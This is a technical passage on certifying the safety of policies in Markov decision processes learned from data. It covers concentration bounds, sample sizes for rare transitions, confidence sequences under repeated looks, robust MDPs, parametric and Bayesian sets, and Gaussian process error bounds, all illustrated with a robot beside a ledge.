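Meggendorfer and colleagues measured the effect on nine benchmark problems. They computed a result from a fixed set of samples with the usual method (Hoeffding intervals and an equal division of δ), then looked for the smallest part of the data from which their improved method gave at least the same precision. The improved method needed from about 2 to 134 times fewer samples, with the largest reduction being from 61,140 to 455.

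### A ball around the whole distribution

Instead of bounding each probability separately, the builders can bound the L1 distance between the true and observed distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. If the action has m possible next states, this distance is at most

√(2 ln((2^m − 2)/δ′) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ′. The distributions within this distance of the observed one form an L1 ball. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, attribute the inequality to Weissman and colleagues (2003) and note that it is central to the proof for UCRL, a well-known exploration algorithm. Half the radius can serve directly as ε in the simulation lemma.

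For two next states, the ball contains the same distributions as a Hoeffding interval. For three, it contains the distributions that satisfy three Hoeffding intervals, one per state, each computed with δ′/3. In the example above, the ball's radius is 0.098, twice the Hoeffding margin.

With more next states, the better choice depends on how many of them are dangerous. Suppose an action has ten about equally likely next states and the robot has tried it 1,000 times. At δ′ = 5%, the ball allows any single probability to be off by up to 7.0 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the Hoeffding intervals. The intervals are therefore better if only one next state is dangerous. If five are dangerous, the ball is better because it still limits the error in their total probability to 7.0 points, whereas the intervals allow all five frequencies to be too low at once, so the total risk could be 27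 points higher than observed.

The radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of next states. For this reason, Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer separate intervals and suggest rewriting the model so that every action has few outcomes. Later work, including *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018), tightens the L1 bound.

### How much data a rare transition needs

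Safety often depends on transitions that have never occurred in the data. Suppose the robot has tried one move n times without slipping, and the builders want 95% confidence that the slip probability is below 0.00001. Then n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99999), or about 300,000, by the same calculation used earlier for 3,000 test moves.

A 95% Hoeffding interval with a half-width of 0.00001 requires ln(40)/(2 × 0.00001²) tries, or about 18 billion. At one try per second, that would take more than 580 years of testing, compared with three and a half days for the exact calculation.

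A one-sided Hoeffding bound would still need 15 billion tries, so comparing a one-sided bound with a two-sided interval explains only a small part of this gap. The main reason for the gap is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for far more noise than a rare event produces. After 300,000 tries, the frequency of an event with probability ½ has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, compared with about 0.000006 for an event with probability 0.00001.

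The gap between the exact method and the Hoeffding interval widens as the limit gets stricter. To show that p is below a small limit u after no occurrences, the exact method needs about 3/u tries and the Hoeffding interval about 1.8/u². Making the limit ten times stricter therefore takes ten times as much data with the exact method and a hundred times as much with the Hoeffding interval. The empirical Bernstein bound also scales well when there are no occurrences, because its variance term vanishes. Its one-sided version needs about 860,000 tries.

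For common transitions, the choice of formula matters much less. Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough to estimate every transition probability to a given precision, whatever the data. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson intervals reduced this number by a factor of only 1.28 on average. This task is hardest at a frequency of one half, where Hoeffding's allowance for noise is about right.

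### Transitions that may not exist

The calculation for a slip assumes that the builders know a slip is possible. The support of an action's next-state distribution is the set of states that have a non-zero probability after the action. If the builders know the support, they give an interval for the probability of each state in it and set every other probability to zero.

If they don't know the support, they can rely instead on a known minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this to decide when a group of states has no exit. If an action could leave the group, the probability of never seeing it do so in n tries would be at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. This is no more than δ′ once

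n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − p_min).

For δ′ = 5% and p_min = 0.001, about 3,000 tries are enough. For p_min = 0.00001, it takes about 300,000. That is the same number as before, but the builders can now conclude that the probability is zero, not just below 0.00001.

That extra strength comes entirely from the assumption. For the robot, the assumption would mean that a wheel either slips at least once in 100,000 moves on average or can never slip. This is hard to defend for rubber on a smooth floor. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that a minimum is often available for chemical reactions, whose rates have known bounds. People are more likely to know which errors can happen than how rare those errors can be.

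With neither kind of knowledge, the builders can still certify a limited horizon if they know all the states. After 300,000 tries without a slip, the slip probability is below 0.00001 with 95% confidence. The probability of a fall is then at most 0.1% over the next 100 moves, but it could be as high as 95% over the next 300,000. Over an unlimited horizon, it is 1 if slips have any positive probability and 0 if they are impossible. No finite amount of data can distinguish these two cases, so a guarantee for such a horizon is impossible in general.

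Ashok and colleagues estimate the probability of reaching a goal using only lower bounds on the transition probabilities. In their example, an action leads to a dead end in four of five tries. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding margin is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of success is at most 0.68.

The lower bounds add up to less than 1, and the method has to assign the remaining probability to the worst possible outcome. When the number of next states for each action is known and all of them have been observed, that outcome is the worst of those states. When only p_min is known, the remaining probability could belong to an unobserved state, so the calculation has to allow for guaranteed success as well as guaranteed failure from that state.

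Both versions ran for 30 minutes on 16 problems, some of them two-player games. Given the number of next states, the algorithm brought the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the answer below 0.01 in 15 problems. Given only p_min, it brought the gap below 0.1 in six problems and learned nothing in five.

### Why it matters when the builders stop

The formulas so far assume that the builders fix the number of tries in advance. In practice, the builders are more likely to collect some data, compute a result, and collect more data if the result isn't good enough.

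Suppose the slip probability is exactly 0.00001, so a certificate that it is below 0.00001 would be wrong. The builders plan 300,000 tries and will certify the robot if none ends in a slip, which gives them a 5% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. One try ends in a slip. The exact bound for one slip would allow them to certify the robot after about 474,000 tries, so they keep testing. If a second slip occurs, they extend the test to 630,000 tries.

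Each bound is valid for a test whose length is fixed in advance, but the whole procedure issues a wrong certificate with probability 7.6% if it allows one extension and 9.4% if it allows two. If it allows unlimited extensions, it will eventually issue a wrong certificate with probability 1.

This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average deviates from the true mean over an endless series of observations. Ordinary confidence intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the largest deviations shrink more slowly, in proportion to √(ln ln n / n), so the intervals miss the true mean again and again.

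Kueffner and colleagues prove a general version for intervals that contain the observed frequency and shrink at the usual rate, including all three kinds described above. For some true probabilities, such as ½, and a small enough δ′, at least one interval in an infinite sequence misses the true value with probability 1.

Waiting for a single Hoeffding interval to become narrow is safer than waiting for a favourable answer, because the interval's width depends only on the number of tries and the builders could have calculated the stopping point in advance. But algorithms usually wait for a narrow interval around the final answer, such as the probability of a fall. The width of that interval depends on the observations, so the stopping point can't be calculated in advance.

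Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a process of two steps. The first step succeeds with an unknown probability p, and if it fails, the process ends in failure. The second step always succeeds, so the probability of overall success is p. An algorithm that does not know this estimates both steps separately and multiplies the two intervals:

1. The algorithm has tried the second step so rarely that its interval still runs from 0 to 1.
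2. It has tried the first step many times, and the interval for that step has an upper end U.
3. The product of the two intervals runs from 0 to U, so its width is U.
4. The user has asked for a width below ε, and ε happens to equal p.
5. The algorithm therefore stops as soon as U falls below p, which is exactly when the interval it returns no longer contains the true answer.

By the law of the iterated logarithm, this moment comes with probability 1. The algorithm always returns a wrong interval, even though each of its intervals would be valid for a fixed number of tries. (An algorithm that knows the second step has only one possible outcome would avoid the mistake, but the example can be repaired by making that step fail very rarely.)

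Most methods for verifying an unknown MDP from samples repeatedly collect data, build an interval MDP and compute bounds on the answer until the bounds are close enough. Kueffner and colleagues examined seven earlier methods of this type. Six used the full δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. The seventh, by Ashok and colleagues, divided δ among the rounds, but its published code had a bug in that step.

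Results can still be correct when their proof fails. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing programs failed reliably with Hoeffding intervals, and they attribute this to the width of the intervals. For a probability of ½ and a large number of tries, a 95% Hoeffding interval misses the true value only about 0.7% of the time, so even checking it seven times without correction would keep the total error below 5%. The deviations in the law of the iterated logarithm would reach the edge of such an interval only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ tries.

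Replacing Hoeffding intervals with tighter ones removes this slack. Kueffner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found repeated checking with Clopper–Pearson intervals exceeds the stated error in some settings. A program that has worked well for years could therefore become unsound after an apparently harmless switch to tighter intervals.

### Spending δ over time

The simplest fix is to divide δ among the looks as well as the transitions. If the builders decide beforehand to look at most twice, they can allow an error probability of 2.5% each time. At the first look, they then need about 369,000 tries without a slip instead of 300,000.

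If the number of looks is unlimited, the shares must shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds δ. Ashok and colleagues use δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. Another choice is 6δ/(π²i²) for look i, which also adds up to δ. With δ = 5%, the twentieth look gets 0.0000048% under the halving rule and 0.0076% under the squared rule. At that look, a Hoeffding interval of the same width needs 1.7 times as much data under the halving rule as under the squared rule.

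The halving rule can even stop the intervals from shrinking. If the builders look at the data after every 100 tries, each new batch only just offsets the smaller share of δ, so the Hoeffding margin never falls below about 0.059, however much data they collect. Looking less and less often avoids this, but leaves long gaps in which new data cannot improve the result.

### Confidence sequences from a betting game

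An interval computed after 1,001 tries uses almost the same data as one computed after 1,000, so their errors largely coincide. The union bound ignores this overlap and adds up the intervals' error probabilities. Confidence sequences, whose intervals remain valid together however often anyone looks, can take advantage of the overlap.

One construction uses an imaginary betting game. To test whether the slip probability could be some value q, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each try at odds that would be fair if q were correct. Before each try, the gambler makes a forecast f of the slip probability from the earlier tries. A slip multiplies the capital by f/q, and a try without a slip multiplies it by (1 − f)/(1 − q). If q is the true probability, the expected multiplier is

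q × f/q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)/(1 − q) = f + (1 − f) = 1.

The gambler therefore cannot expect to gain or lose, whatever the forecasts. The gambler's capital is a test martingale, which is a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and always has an expected next value equal to its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches 1/δ′ is at most δ′. For δ′ = 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a capital of 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would expect to finish with more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

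The builders run one such game for every possible value of q and discard a value once the gambler's capital in its game exceeds 1/δ′. The remaining values form the confidence set. The true probability has at most a δ′ chance of ever being discarded, so the builders can check the set after every try and stop at any time.

For the slip example, Kueffner and colleagues' Beta test, with the neutral setting they use, amounts to the forecast (k + 1)/(i + 1) before try number i, where k is the number of slips so far. After n tries without a slip, the capital of the gambler who is testing q is

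1 / ((n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ).

For q = 0.00001, this exceeds 20 after about 1.74 million tries. To be free to stop at any time, the builders therefore need almost six times as much data as for a single planned look, but still about 10,000 times less than with an ordinary Hoeffding interval. Forecasts suited to rare events would reduce the amount of data needed, as long as the gambler makes each one before seeing the result.

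The same game works for a whole distribution if the gambler forecasts the probability of every possible next state, and δ does not have to be divided among these states. The resulting set has no simple formula. But given a value for each next state, a one-dimensional search finds the distribution in the set with the lowest average value, which is what a worst-case check of a policy needs. Kueffner and colleagues call this method the value test.

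### Fifty times fewer samples

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 15 benchmark models with between 62 and about 345,000 states. The models included communication protocols, a sensor network and a version of Pac-Man. Each method had to estimate, to a set precision, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, with 90% or 99% confidence. They compared the methods by the average number of samples used over ten runs, each limited to 120 seconds.

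For each model, they divided a method's sample count by that of the best method, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. A score of 4 means a method typically needed four times as many samples as the best one.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Beta test | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson, halving rule, continuous updates | 1.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson, squared rule, separate rounds | 5.9 |
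| Hoeffding, squared rule, separate rounds | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding, halving rule, separate rounds | 22 |
| Ashok and colleagues' method, corrected | 50 |

The authors conclude that their approach needs about 50 times fewer samples on average than the earlier sound method. That figure compares the earlier method with the best method for each model. If the earlier method is compared with the value test alone, the scores imply a factor of about 38. The factor also depends on the treatment of runs that hit the time limit, which count as using twice as many samples as the worst method. The value test timed out on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1.

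Betting games account for only part of the gain. Ordinary Clopper–Pearson intervals with the halving rule score 19 in separate rounds, but 1.6 when the algorithm updates them continuously, which is almost as good as the Beta test's 1.5.

The older methods divide δ first among rounds and then among transitions. The new ones first divide it among the actions in each state, then give each action its own schedule, which advances only when the algorithm tries that action. The algorithm can therefore update its estimates during a run and focus its next tries where they matter most.

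In separate experiments on single distributions, the value test was always among the best methods. It was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals that used all of δ for a single look, because it bounds the average value directly instead of bounding each probability separately.

All these experiments took place in simulation with a known support. The algorithm could restart from the initial state at any time and could enter unsafe states to learn about them.

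## Checking a policy against every model in the set

An interval MDP usually contains infinitely many transition models, so the builders have to search for the worst one rather than check each one. Researchers describe this search as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent, nature. The agent chooses a policy, and nature then picks the model in the set under which that policy does worst. An MDP with a set of possible transition functions instead of one is called a robust MDP.

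### Working backwards from the goal

Suppose the robot has to reach the far side of the platform within the horizon without falling. Let V(s, t) be the highest probability of success that any policy can guarantee from state s with t steps left. It is always 1 at the goal and 0 after a fall. In every other state it is 0 when no steps are left. The robust Bellman equation gives all the remaining values:

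V(s, t) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′, t − 1) ].

Here P(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the data allow for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The agent chooses the action that gives the maximum, and nature chooses the distribution that gives the minimum. To check a single policy, the builders replace the maximum with that policy's action. Robust value iteration applies the equation to every state for t = 1, then t = 2, and so on up to the horizon.

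Applying the equation once to one state is called a backup. Suppose a robot's move can end in a crash, at the goal, or on a slow patch of floor from which the robot still succeeds with probability 0.8.

| Next state | Value | Interval | Estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.65 to 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

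Nature finds the worst distribution as follows:

1. It gives every next state its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to assign.
2. It gives as much as it can to the state with the lowest value. The crash takes 0.05, which leaves 0.20.
3. It moves on to the next-lowest value. The slow patch can rise from 0.1 to 0.3, which uses up the rest, so the goal stays at 0.65.

The worst-case value is 0.05 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.89, compared with 0.94 under the estimated probabilities. The builders therefore have to plan for a failure probability of 11% instead of 6%. If a second action succeeded with a known probability of 0.90, the robust policy would choose it, even though the first action has a higher estimated value.

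Using only the lower limits, as Ashok and colleagues do, would put all of the unassigned 0.25 on the crash and lower the worst-case value from 0.89 to 0.73. With both limits, assigning as much probability as possible to the best states first gives 0.98, so the value of this move lies between 0.89 and 0.98 for every model in the set.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that this recursion gives the robust value. The proof requires a set in which nature's choice in one state does not limit its later choices. Nature can then minimise over the later steps first and treat the result as a fixed number when it chooses the present distribution.

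In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui independently derived the same recursion. They calculated that for suitable sets it takes only about log(N/ε) times as long as the ordinary one, where N is the horizon and ε is the precision of the answer. They advised against intervals because they thought these could describe statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Their own sets contain the distributions under which the observed counts are likely enough. But they set the threshold for "likely enough" by resampling or by a large-sample approximation, so these sets lack the guarantee for a finite number of tries that a certificate needs.

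When the horizon is unlimited, t rounds of the recursion give the probability of success within t steps, which can only rise as t grows. The builders can therefore stop early and still have a valid lower bound on success. If they run the same recursion for the probability of a fall, stopping early understates the danger, so they also need a decreasing upper bound. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* where such an upper bound stays at 1 forever, although the true value is 0.1. They solve this by multiplying the upper bound by a factor slightly below 1 in every round until the two bounds meet. The returned value never overstates the guaranteed probability of success.

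### A model that changes from step to step

The recursion lets nature choose a new distribution each time the robot returns to the same cell, but the statistical method used to compute the intervals assumes a fixed, unknown transition probability.

This difference can be large. Suppose the robot waits beside a loading bay, and a lift comes down into the bay at step two. On each step the robot rolls into the bay with an unknown probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. If it is in the bay, it always rolls out on the next step. The lift hits it only if it stays put on the first step and rolls in on the second. For a fixed p, this has probability (1 − p)p, which is at most 25%. If p can change between steps, the probability can reach 64%, with p = 0.2 on the first step and p = 0.8 on the second.

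Nilim and El Ghaoui found the game with a fixed model hard to solve, so they derive the set of models by assuming the model is fixed, then solve the easier game in which it may change. A certificate from the easier game is valid for the fixed-model game too, because the easier game includes models that never change. When costs are discounted, the two games have the same value over an infinite horizon, and over a finite horizon the gap between their values shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

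The policy also tolerates real changes in the transition probabilities, provided they stay inside the set. This is of limited use because, as Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledge, it is difficult to estimate a meaningful set for a changing system. If q varies with the weather, for example, counts pooled over all days do not show how much it can vary.

### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Iyengar's proof assumes rectangularity. A set of models is (s, a)-rectangular if the transition distribution for each action in each state can be chosen independently of the others. Interval MDPs have this property because each action in each state has its own intervals. Iyengar calls rectangularity a form of independence assumption and warns that it is not always appropriate.

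Suppose a bent axle makes a robot veer in 1% of its moves. It veers left with probability θ and right with probability 0.01 − θ, and tests show that θ is between 0.002 and 0.008. The route has five moves with a ledge on the left, then five with a ledge on the right, and the robot falls if it veers toward the ledge. Raising the probability of veering left lowers the probability of veering right, so for any single value of θ the robot falls in at most 4.9% of runs. A rectangular set allows θ to differ between the two halves of the route, so the worst case has a 0.008 probability of veering toward the ledge on every move. The robust failure probability is then 7.7%. If the limit is 5%, the check rejects the policy even though it is safe under every model that could be true.

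Such errors can only make the check reject policies that are safe under every model in the original set. The rectangular set contains all of those models and some impossible ones, so any policy that passes the check is safe if the original set contains the true model.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps different states independent but allows the set to link the actions within a state. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and its builders know that the two slip probabilities add up to at most 2%. If the robot always goes left, its worst-case slip probability is 2%. If it tosses a coin to choose a side, its slip probability is at most 1%, however the 2% is divided. The best robust policy may therefore have to choose at random, whereas a deterministic policy is always enough for (s, a)-rectangular sets. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes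 with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives algorithms for several common kinds of s-rectangular sets, which often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

This does not help with the axle, which affects many cells at once. For sets with arbitrary links between states, even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Ho and colleagues credit this result to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), not the later work of the same title by Suilen and colleagues. The problem is hard because each shared unknown must have the same value everywhere, so the worst model can no longer be found one state at a time. The harm that a value does in one cell has to be weighed against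 the harm it prevents in another.

In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that the two rectangular kinds of model set are essentially the only ones for which a step-by-step recursion works whatever the rewards are. Other kinds need extra conditions for it to work.

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, prove that the exact robust value of a given policy can be computed in polynomial time for discounted rewards and (s, a)-rectangular sets with flat sides, such as intervals and L1 balls. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given value may be harder, since a polynomial-time method for that would also settle a long-standing question about parity games, a type of infinite two-player game. A certificate needs only the easier calculation because the agent has already chosen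 its policy.

### Using what the transitions have in common

The builders often know how transition probabilities are related but not their values. A parametric MDP represents these relationships by defining each probability as a formula with unknown parameters, such as θ and 0.01 − θ for the axle.

The simplest use is parameter tying, which pools the counts of all transitions that have the same formula. Suppose the robot has made 300 moves without a slip in each of the ten cells along the ledge. If the builders treat the cells separately and divide δ = 5% among them, they can only bound each slip probability at 1.75% and the ten-move failure probability at 16.2%. If they assume the floor is the same everywhere, they can use all 3,000 moves to bound a single slip probability, which lowers the bound on the ten-move failure probability to 1%. The data are the same, so the improvement comes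 from the assumption about the floor, which would be false if even one cell were oily.

Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to different formulas that share parameters. In their example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover through two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position. An interval for this probability at one position rules out some pairs of reliabilities, and the pairs consistent with the intervals at all positions form a confidence region.

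Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at position A, where the interval is 0.78 to 0.82, and 0.9 and 0.1 at position B, where the interval is 0.86 to 0.90. The rover has never been at position C, where the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so separate intervals would allow any probability from 0 to 1 there. But the formula for C is twice the formula for A minus the formula for B, so the probability at C must lie between 2 × 0.78 − 0.90 = 0.66 and 2 × 0.82 − 0.86 = 0.78.

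Using the region exactly would again be NP-hard in general, since the reliabilities are the same at every position. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge it in three ways:

- **Separate choices for each action.** Nature may choose any pair of reliabilities from the region, but a different pair for each action in each state. This is the tightest version, and it requires the solution of a small optimisation problem for every action in every round.
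- **One range per formula.** The program computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region once, then solves an ordinary interval MDP.
- **One range per parameter.** The program keeps only a range for each reliability. In the example, θ₁ lies between 0.87 and 0.93 and θ₂ between 0.63 and 0.77, so the range at position A becomes 0.75 to 0.85, which is wider than the interval from the data.

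All three contain the original region, so guarantees proved for them also hold for that region. When the formulas contain products of parameters, linear bounds on these products keep the calculation manageable but enlarge the region a little more.

The experiments used 100,000 simulated runs per problem and a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives the range each method could certify for the value of the true model's best policy. The values are probabilities for the first two problems and expected rewards for the others. The separate intervals already include parameter tying.

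| Problem | States | Separate intervals | Range per parameter | Range per formula | Separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.177 to 0.833 | 0.488 to 0.515 | Timed out |
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.550 to 0.928 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Betting game | 13,500 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 | 25.8 to 28.7 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Engagement | 1,994 | 38.4 to 49.3 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 39.8 to 45 | 39.8 to 45 |
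| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | 25.4 to 31.7 | Timed out | Timed out |

For the rover, separate intervals could not certify any chance of success. Using one range per formula certified a 48.8% chance from the same data and took 115 seconds instead of 92. This method offers the best compromise on most of the problems, but it could not solve the largest betting problem, which has about 185,000 different formulas, within the two-hour limit.

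The guarantee now depends on the formulas as well as the data. The builders can partly test the formulas by checking whether any parameter values fit all the intervals. If none do, the region is empty, which happens with probability at most δ when the formulas are correct. An empty region is therefore evidence that the formulas are wrong, and the builders can go back to separate intervals. A nonempty region is only weak evidence that the formulas are correct, because wide intervals can hide the fact that one cell is slightly more slippery than its formula allows.

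### Guarantees that depend on a prior

Builders may also have knowledge too vague for a formula, such as experience with similar robots. Bayesian methods express it as a prior, a probability distribution over transition models that describes what the builders believe before testing. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed choosing the policy with the best percentile under the posterior. With δ = 5%, a policy's percentile is the highest value it reaches with a posterior probability of 95%.

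Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use the posterior to build sets for a robust MDP. For each state and action, they draw many distributions from the posterior and measure their L1 distance from the posterior mean. They choose the smallest ball around the mean that leaves out less than δ/(SA) of the posterior probability, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The ball can be much smaller than a Hoeffding set if the prior is informative.

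The sets can be made smaller still, because an ordinary confidence set protects every policy at once and the builders need protection only for the policy they will use. In the backup above, the only quantity that matters is 0.8 times the probability of the slow patch plus the probability of the goal. The program can compute this number for each distribution drawn from the posterior and take the value that only a share δ/(SA) of the results fall below. But the 0.8 depends on the sets in later states, and those sets depend on the policy. The algorithm therefore starts with small sets and solves the robust MDP. If the sets do not protect the resulting values, it enlarges them and solves again.

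Kueffner and colleagues' value test bounds an average value directly in a similar way, but it needs no prior.

The guarantees so far use the usual method, which, as Petrik and Russell explain, treats the true model as fixed and the data as random, so its 95% applies to every possible true model. The Bayesian method instead treats the data as fixed and the true model as random, so its 95% is an average over the models that are plausible under the prior.

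Suppose data from earlier robots justify a prior equivalent to 9,000 moves without a slip. After 3,000 more moves without a slip, the posterior gives 95% probability that q is below 0.025%, compared with a bound of 0.1% from the new data alone. A robot whose true slip probability is 0.03% has a 41% chance of completing the 3,000 moves without a slip, and the builders would then get a bound that is too low. The stated 95% is still correct on average if robots vary as the prior describes. If this robot has a different type of tyre, the prior may not apply to it, and the new data are too few to reveal the mistake.

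### When an interval includes zero

If a transition's probability interval runs from 0 to some positive number, nature can remove the transition from the model by setting its probability to 0. The recursion for the probability of reaching a given state handles this without any change. Schnitzer and colleagues note that this is a problem for richer requirements, whose outcome may depend on which transitions exist.

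As with slips over an unlimited horizon, the guaranteed probability can depend on whether a transition exists at all. If a gate opens with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 on each push, a robot that keeps pushing will eventually get through with probability 1. If the interval is 0 to 0.1, the set includes a model in which the gate never opens, so the guaranteed probability is 0.

Engineers write richer requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "keep returning to the charger and never fall". A program translates the requirement into an automaton, which reads the sequence of system states and tracks progress toward meeting the requirement. Some automata are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to more than one next state. For example, an automaton that checks whether the robot eventually stays at the charger for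 good may, whenever the robot is there, either remain in its current state or move to one that marks the start of the final stay.

Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a positive lower limit or is impossible. Nature can then change how likely a transition is, but not whether it exists. In a stable model, checking a temporal requirement takes two steps:

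1. The program finds the states from which the robot can meet the requirement with probability 1. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so the program can ignore the intervals.
2. It uses robust value iteration to find the highest guaranteed probability of reaching one of those states.

In an unstable model, this division can give the wrong answer. Bahmani and colleagues construct one in which the best policy meets its requirement with probability at least 2/3, but a policy chosen to reach the states where success is certain does so with probability only 1/3.

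Guessing also becomes harder, because nature can wait until the automaton has guessed and then remove a transition that the guess relied on. The program therefore needs an automaton whose guesses depend only on the past and still work against an opponent. Avoiding guesses altogether can make the automaton exponentially larger. The general method also turns the interval MDP into an explicit game that lists each of nature's extreme choices. A single action with 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, gives nature about 3.9 million such choices.

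The method works at a useful scale for stable models. Bahmani and colleagues checked a range of temporal requirements on stable models of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 14.9 million transitions. They argue that models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model.

That is true of the estimates, but not always of the intervals around them. In the earlier example with 1,000 tries, the Hoeffding interval for cell C included zero although the robot had reached C 20 times, while the Clopper–Pearson interval excluded it. Whether the simpler method applies can therefore depend on the formula. Bahmani and colleagues show that a method for unknown nonlinear systems may produce intervals that include zero. If the builders know which transitions are possible, they can replace any lower limit of zero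 for those transitions with a very small positive number, as Schnitzer and colleagues describe. Otherwise, nature can still remove the transitions.

### Proving only that a policy is no worse

When there is too little data for any of these certificates, the builders may still be able to prove a weaker guarantee. If an existing policy produced the data, they can use safe policy improvement to certify, with high confidence, that a new policy is no worse than the existing one, sometimes up to a small tolerance. If no candidate passes, they keep the existing policy.

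Suppose the old policy makes ten moves along the ledge, and a new one makes only eight before crossing to the wall, where it cannot fall. The new policy falls less often for every q between 0 and 1, so we can certify the improvement without any data about q. But if q is 0.3, the old policy falls in 97% of runs and the new one in 94%, so the certificate is correct even though the robot still falls too often to be useful.

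The comparison must use the same model for both policies. If the builders know that q is at most 0.001 but compute the two bounds separately, the new policy could fall in up to 0.8% of runs while the old one might never fall, so the improvement seems uncertain. Using the same model links nature's choices for the two policies, so the comparison loses the independence that makes an ordinary robust check easy. A cautious way to limit the problem is to change the old policy only where the data are plentiful. The two policies then take the same action in all other states, and the data are needed only to settle the remaining differences.

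## Confidence bounds for continuous systems and the smoothness they assume

Counting transitions works only if the robot can try the same action in the same state many times. A real robot's position, heading and speed vary continuously, so it never returns to exactly the same state, and every count stays at zero or one.

The builders could divide the states into cells and count outcomes within each cell. With four state variables, each split into 100 intervals, and three actions, there are 300 million combinations of cell and action. Testing each combination 3,000 times, at one move per second, would take about 28,500 years. Cells also introduce an error that more data cannot remove, because the floor may be more slippery on one side of a cell than on the other.

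Methods for continuous systems instead assume that similar states behave similarly, and they learn a function that predicts the next state. Let z be a state-action pair, and suppose the next state is f(z) plus random noise. The builders need an estimate of f and a bound on the estimate's error that holds for every z, including those the robot has never tried.

### Learning from nearby data

Gaussian process regression is the most common way to get both. It starts from a kernel k(z, z′), which measures how strongly f(z) and f(z′) are related. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(z − z′)²/(2ℓ²)). It equals 1 when the two inputs are the same, 0.61 when they are one length scale ℓ apart, and almost 0 when they are more than three length scales apart.

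The method treats the values of f as random variables with a joint normal distribution, a mean of zero and covariances given by the kernel. After t noisy measurements, the updated mean and variance at any input z are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z).

Here y is the vector of measurements, K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of measured inputs, k(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and each measured input, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The mean μ(z) is the estimate of f(z), and the standard deviation σ(z) measures the uncertainty in that estimate.

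Suppose the robot drives parallel to the ledge and drifts towards it by f(z) millimetres per move, where z is its distance from the ledge in centimetres. The builders measure the drift once, 20 centimetres from the ledge, and get 1 millimetre. They use a length scale of 20 centimetres and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres, so λ is 0.01. With a single measurement y, the formulas reduce to μ = ky/(1 + λ) and σ² = 1 − k²/(1 + λ).

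| Distance from the ledge | Kernel value k | Estimate μ (mm) | Uncertainty σ (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 15 cm | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 10 cm | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 60 cm | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Far from the data, the estimate returns to its prior mean of zero. The model predicts almost no drift at 60 centimetres only because nobody has measured the drift there, and only σ indicates this.

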